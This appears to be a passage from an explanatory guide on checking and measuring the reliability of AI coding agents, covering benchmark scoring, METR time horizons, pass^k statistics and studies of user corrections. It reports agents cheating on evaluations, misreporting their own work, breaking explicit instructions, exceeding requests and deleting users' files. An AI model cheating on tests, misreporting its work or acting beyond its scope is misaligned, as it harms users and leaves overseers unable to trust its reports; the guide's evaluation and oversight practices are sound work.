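A model's measured ability can depend heavily on whether runs in which it cheated count as successes. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures the length of task that AI models can complete, gave two figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 11.3 hours. If cheating counts as success, the figure is over 270 hours. METR said neither figure was robust. Even so, a user who hears that a model can do weeks of work has reason to ask how the testers scored cheating.

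A port, which rewrites a program in another programming language, is easier to check than some other large jobs because the old program still works. A tester can give both versions the same input and compare the results, though this can't find a fault that both versions share. Tests that run the program as a whole often still apply too, and the agent didn't write them. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. The job covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, or almost 49,000 lines a day. To keep up, one person reading for eight hours a day would have to read 1.7 lines every second, so a port done at that speed has to depend mainly on checks that run the code.

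### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

After a failure, most users ask the agent what went wrong. Gupta's agent blamed `mkdir` and its own "gross incompetence", and the PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken. Both agents wrote in the first person, as if confessing to something they remembered.

When a user asks why an agent did something, the model writes its answer as it writes any other message, from the text in its context. That text includes the commands and their output, and sometimes notes the model wrote before acting, but not the computation that led it to choose one command over another. The model therefore writes an explanation that fits the visible events, and the real cause may have been different.

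A reader on frontpage suggests giving a model an invented record of an agent's actions, presented as the model's own history, and asking why it did those things. According to this reader, the model will give reasons for actions it never took. This is one person's experience, not a controlled experiment, but anyone can repeat it in a few minutes.

Another reader replies that the question is still worth asking. A model can read a long record much faster than a person can, and some products give the model text that they don't show to the user. It may discover that a command failed, or that the harness cut off the output before the error message. This is a good reason to have the model read the record, and the user can then look up whatever it finds.

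A reviewer can find the answer to "Which command changed this file, and what did it print?" in the record, but usually not the answer to "Why did you delete my files?" In Gupta's case, the agent offered a guess about `mkdir`, and much the same explanation now appears in an incident database, even though readers found gaps in it.

Turning an agent's explanations into rules carries the same risk. One user on frontpage regularly asked Claude to summarise what had gone wrong and add advice to CLAUDE.md. The results varied, and the agent became less predictable as the advice piled up. If the explanation is wrong, the new rule addresses a problem that didn't exist and takes up context in every later session. A better way to find out whether a rule is needed is to repeat the failed step on a copy, with and without the suspected cause.

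### Accepting or rejecting a run

The user can prepare for the check before the agent starts, by copying the project and writing down one realistic case with a known answer. After the run, these steps cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Compare the project with the copy. Every changed line should have a reason in the request.
2. Look for changed files outside the project, and look at any website, database or other service that the agent could have changed.
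3. Run the original tests. Their number should be the same as before, and none should be skipped.
4. Try the case with the known answer, in the way a customer or colleague would meet it.
5. Compare the closing message with what the other steps showed.

If any check fails, the user should reject the run or ask for a correction. Any part of the work that the user can't check remains unconfirmed, even if the agent's message sounds confident.

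The shop's discount repair is a good example because the agent never found out whether `voucher` holds a percentage or a sum of money. Suppose the owner copied the project to a folder named `before`, then created an empty file named `start` to mark the time. The output below omits the caches that Python creates.

```
$ diff -r ../before .
diff -r ../before/prices.py ./prices.py
2c2
<     return price - percent
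---
>     return price * (1 - percent / 100)
```

The agent changed one line, in the function that the failing test calls. It didn't touch the tests or delete anything in the project.

```
$ find ~ -type f -newer ~/start
/home/ana/shop/prices.py
```

This command lists the files in the owner's home folder that have changed since the agent started, and it finds only the expected one. It can't show deleted files, and it can miss moved files because they often keep their old dates. The agent had no access to the live shop in this example, so there are no services to check.

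```
$ pytest -q --tb=no
....                                   [100%]
4 passed in 0.02s
```

There are still four tests, and `pytest` skipped none of them. The comparison has already shown that the test file is the original one.

For the known case, the owner remembers a customer with an €80 basket and a €5 voucher, who should pay €75. The function `amount_due` in `checkout.py` takes the basket and the voucher and returns the price. The owner runs it in the old copy and then in the new version:

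```
$ cd ../before
$ python3 -c "from checkout import amount_due; print(amount_due(80, 5))"
75
$ cd ../shop
$ python3 -c "from checkout import amount_due; print(amount_due(80, 5))"
76.0
```

The repaired shop charges this customer €1 too much because the agent treated the €5 voucher as 5 percent. Every earlier step went well, and the agent's closing message was accurate about the function and the tests. The owner should still reject the run, because customers with vouchers would pay the wrong price.

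Going back to the old line would make the discount test fail again. The function is right for percentages, and the mistake is in the checkout, which uses it for a sum of money. The owner can therefore keep the edit and send a second request:

```
An €80 basket with a €5 voucher must cost €75. It now costs €76.
Make checkout.py subtract the voucher as an amount. Don't change
discounted() or the existing tests.
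```

Before sending it, the owner adds the €75 case to the test file. The agent then starts with a failing test that it didn't write, and the case stays in the file for the next time someone edits the prices.

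## Deciding from repeated runs how much to delegate

Suppose the agent's second attempt at the discount passes every check, and the customer with the €5 voucher pays €75 again. This one good run is very little evidence that the owner can safely hand over all price changes and stop checking them. An agent that fails 19 out of 20 such jobs would still have a 5% chance of getting this one right.

Published scores have the same weakness when they rest on one attempt per task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which repeated 500 tasks ten times each, criticises other studies for relying too often on a single run and rarely stating how many they used.

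### Succeeding on average and succeeding every time

The average pass rate is the share of all runs that succeed. The SkillsBench results are averages of this kind. An owner who gives the agent the same job every week also needs to know how likely it is that all the runs will succeed. Researchers call this pass^k, where *k* is the number of runs. The similar term pass@k means the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. For a job with a 90% chance of success each time, the figures for eight runs are:

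```
average pass rate                    =  90%
all eight succeed        0.9^8       =  43%
at least one succeeds    1 - 0.1^8   =  99.999999%
```

The last figure is useful only if the agent works on disposable copies and a reliable test can identify a good result. If every result goes straight into the shop, the 43% figure matters more.

The 43% is also right only if the success rate is exactly 90%. If the owner has seen nine successes in ten runs, the true rate could easily be 75%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an unbiased estimate for pass@k, calculated from every possible group of *k* runs among those observed. The same method works for pass^k. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs out of ten, and only 9 of them leave out the failed run, so the estimated chance that all eight runs succeed is 20%.

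An average success rate across many different tasks also doesn't show how reliably an agent solves each one. An agent could average 90% by having a 90% chance of success on every task, or by always solving nine tasks in ten and never solving the tenth. If each task were run eight times, the first agent would succeed in all eight runs on about 43% of the tasks, and the second on 90%.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each and passed 19.3% of the runs. It passed 12 tasks (13.8%) every time and another 12 only some of the time, so it was inconsistent on half of the 24 tasks it passed at least once. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) likewise sorts tasks into those an agent solves always, sometimes or never.

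A task that the agent never solves is at least predictable, and the owner can do it themselves instead of delegating it. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on multi-stage data analysis. In one category of task, 11 of 13 agents didn't get a single task right on all three attempts. Rerunning a task that the agent never solves is unlikely to help unless something changes, such as the playbook.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of a set of customer service problems and general research questions in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the pass rate on one task. The score is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, 0 if it passes half the time, and 0.64 if it passes 90% of the time. Consistency was low for every model. Over 24 months of new releases, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability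 only slightly. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, so a test should include the different ways the user might phrase the request.

### Why long jobs are hard to predict

A single run can contain hundreds of steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and it never repairs one, the chance of 100 correct steps is:

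```
0.99^100 = 37%
```

Real agents do repair errors. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1% per step, and its chance of finishing 100 steps with no unrepaired error rises to 90% (0.999^100). But it can only fix errors that it notices, and it can easily miss a silent one, such as a `sed` edit that changed nothing.

Errors also tend to come in groups. Once the agent had assumed that the voucher was a percentage, each later step relied on that assumption. If the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer runs, more than 37% of runs will have none, but the remaining runs will each have more. The success rate per step is therefore a poor predictor of how a long job will go. It is better to run the whole job several times and count the successes.

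### What a Terminal-Bench score means

Terminal-Bench, which supplied the tasks for several of the experiments described earlier, tests agents on whole jobs. Each task has a written instruction, a container with the necessary files, and a verifier that checks the result. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, early tasks also came with a solution script that a person had verified.

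Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 tasks in seven domains, and the results include databases, mathematical proofs, engineering drawings and music scores. The organisers run an agent that tries to cheat on each task before accepting it. The verifier runs in its own container, which makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the tests.

The official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard uses five runs per task. It lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% in Codex CLI but 78.2% in Terminal-Bench's own harness, each with a margin of about two points. Scores vary even more with the task set. Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 83.8% of tasks on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. Neither figure measures how often the same agent would succeed at a shop owner's own jobs.

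Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench set an eight-hour time limit for every task, fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, which left 66. Two of the removed tasks had become too easy, since all the newest models solved them five times out of five. AnotherWrapper's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), an index of published scores, puts Claude Sonnet 5.5 first at 70.6% as of 24 November 2026. That is about double the best score on version 3.0 (34.4%), but the models, the tasks and the time limits all changed.

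### Time horizons at different success rates

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The best models at the time had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to measure an agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take when they succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. It is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person.

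Asking for a higher success rate shortens the horizon a great deal:

| Model | 50% success | 80% success |
| - | - | - |
| Claude Opus 4.5, first estimate | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For Mythos Preview, METR says it can't measure reliably above 16 hours with these tasks. The 80% figure is second-hand, from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam, gives 4 hours instead.

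Few people would let an agent work on a live system with an 80% success rate. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on the method. As a rough illustration, the Mythos figures can be extended along a curve of the same type:

```
16 h / (16 h / 3.1 h)^3.3 = about 4 minutes
```

The exponent is ln 99 / ln 4, which converts odds of 4 to 1 (80%) into odds of 99 to 1 (99%). With Naam's 4 hours, the result is about 10 minutes. Neither number is a measurement, but a horizon of many hours at 50% success could well shrink to minutes at 99%.

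The curve also averages over tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always solved a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is presumably the 50% horizon. Models did worse when the work required judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff didn't find any of the evaluations designed by models useful.

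Results from real work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for one kind of programming. Naam uses company data like these to calculate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

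Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. His figures differ from METR's partly because METR times people who are new to a task, and an employee who knows the system would be faster. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes its warning that very few of them are "punishing". A long horizon is therefore weak evidence about jobs in which a single mistake does lasting damage.

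### Scoring completion and scope separately

An agent can complete a job and delete the wrong file along the way, so completion and scope need separate scores. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its runs and takes an out-of-scope action in 10%. The share of runs that are both complete and in scope is 90% if all the out-of-scope actions happened in failed runs, but only 80% if they all happened in completed runs. The tester can't tell which is true from the two averages, so they have to count the runs that meet both conditions. The chance that eight out of eight runs meet both is 43% at the 90% rate and 17% at the 80% rate.

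The severity of violations matters as well. To compute a safety score, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of runs with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of runs and an agent with high-severity violations in 1% would both score 0.99, though most owners would much prefer the first. For a similar reason, they leave safety out of their overall reliability score, since an average can hide a rare catastrophe. A tester should also keep a list of the worst things the agent did.

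### How often users correct agents in ordinary work

Two large studies have examined recorded sessions instead of test tasks. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions, 14,789 from chat histories that developers had published with their code and 5,785 from an early version of the second study's dataset. A language model searched the sessions for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second check discarded almost half of these episodes as poorly supported, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

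The table gives the share of episodes with each kind of problem. An episode can have more than one.

| Problem | Terminal sessions | Code editor sessions |
| - | - | - |
| Broke an explicit instruction | 49.5% | 32.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Misunderstood the request | 24.3% | 28.4% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 9.3% | 12.8% |
| Wrote faulty code | 8.5% | 22.9% |
| Did more than the request | 7.8% | 11.5% |
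| Issued a malformed command | 4.3% | 2.1% |

In terminal sessions, developers objected to a broken instruction nearly six times as often as to faulty code. Some of this difference may come from the method, because a developer who quietly fixes a small bug leaves no objection in the record.

In about 90% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust, and another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting unsaved work. That is about one per 1,900 sessions, but the figure is rough because the model's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time. People were also watching these sessions and may have stopped other agents before they did similar damage.

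*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who installed a tool that records their sessions and agreed to publish the records. Its September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back against it in 50.2% of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns.

By contrast, Tang and colleagues found only about one episode per 20 user messages in terminal sessions, probably mainly because they use a stricter definition. Baumann and colleagues also count corrections that merely add missing information, while Tang and colleagues can group several objections to the same problem into one episode. Neither figure measures the share of jobs that failed.

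A language model scored the SWE-chat sessions for success out of 100. The average was 73.2, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. These scores probably overstate success, because the dataset excludes sessions whose work the user abandoned entirely. If users had abandoned 20% of all sessions and each of those scored zero, the average would fall to 58.6.

### What a series of clean runs proves

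The most relevant evidence comes from the owner's own jobs. Call a run clean if independent checks show that the agent completed the job and stayed in scope. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a series is the one at which this chance drops to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05,   so   p ≈ 3/n
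```

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The table uses the exact formula, which gives slightly lower values than 3/*n* when *n* is small.

| Clean runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
| - | - |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One hundred clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence. At a 3% rate, the next hundred runs would contain at least one failure 95% of the time. If one of the first hundred had failed, the upper bound would be 4.7%.

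The formula assumes independent runs. Suppose the owner collects 100 clean runs by repeating 20 jobs five times each. If success depended only on the job, the repeats would add no information, and the bound would be 14%, as for 20 runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, 78% of the variation in scores was between tasks. If the same share applied here, the 100 runs would give about as much information as 24 independent runs (100 / (1 + 4 × 0.78)), and the bound would be about 12%.

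The outcomes of runs on the same project can also be related. Tang and colleagues found a problem in 51.9% of sessions that followed a session with a problem, compared with 33.6% of the others. The owner will learn more from 100 different jobs spread over several weeks than from one job repeated 100 times.

### Comparing the bound with the cost of a failure

Whether 3% is good enough depends on what a failure costs. Let *s* be what the owner saves each time the agent does the job, and *L* the cost of the worst failure. If the owner treats every failure as the worst one, delegation pays when:

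```
(3/n) × L < s,   so   n > 3L/s
```

Here are two invented jobs at the shop. Each saves the owner 20 minutes, worth €10.

| | Sorting product photos | Issuing refunds |
| - | - | - |
| Worst failure | The owner spends an hour restoring a copy and sorting by hand | The agent refunds every order |
| Cost of that failure | €30 | €30,000 |
| Clean runs needed | 9 | 9,000 |

The owner can test the photo job in an afternoon. Testing the refund job would take 900 days at ten jobs a day, and the model would change long before the test ended.

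If the agent has never refunded every order in *n* runs, the upper bound on the rate of that failure is also 3/*n*, even though a small failure, such as a wrong refund of €20, is far more likely. The test runs can't justify a lower figure, so it has to come from somewhere else, such as a limit on what the agent can do. The session records show eleven cases in 20,574 sessions, a rate of about 0.05%, which is above the 0.03% at which the refund job breaks even.

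Lowering the cost of a mistake is much easier. If the payment service can cap the agent's refunds at €100, the number of clean runs needed falls from 9,000 to 30. Alternatively, the agent can prepare a list and a person can issue the refunds. Rabanser and colleagues recommend demanding more reliability as an agent gets more autonomy. In their example, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, yet unacceptable when it works alone.

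For a new kind of job, the owner can proceed like this:

1. Write down the most damaging thing the agent's access allows, and estimate its cost.
2. Reduce that cost with narrower credentials, a spending cap or a backup that the agent can't delete.
3. Calculate how many clean runs the remaining cost requires.
4. Collect them from varied real jobs while a person checks every result, and record completion and scope separately.
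5. If the number is out of reach, have a person approve the irreversible step and delegate the rest.

The calculation compares averages, so it doesn't suit a step that could put the shop out of business. Saving €10 per job wouldn't make up for that loss, so a person should handle such a step no matter how many runs the agent has completed without error.

When a run fails, the owner should find and fix the cause before starting a new count. An owner who restarts without a fix is just waiting for a lucky streak, and the 3/*n* bound doesn't apply to a streak found that way. The count also starts again when the model, the harness, the playbook or the agent's access changes. Some of these can change without the owner doing anything, so it makes sense to keep checking a few runs each week even after the agent has qualified for the job.
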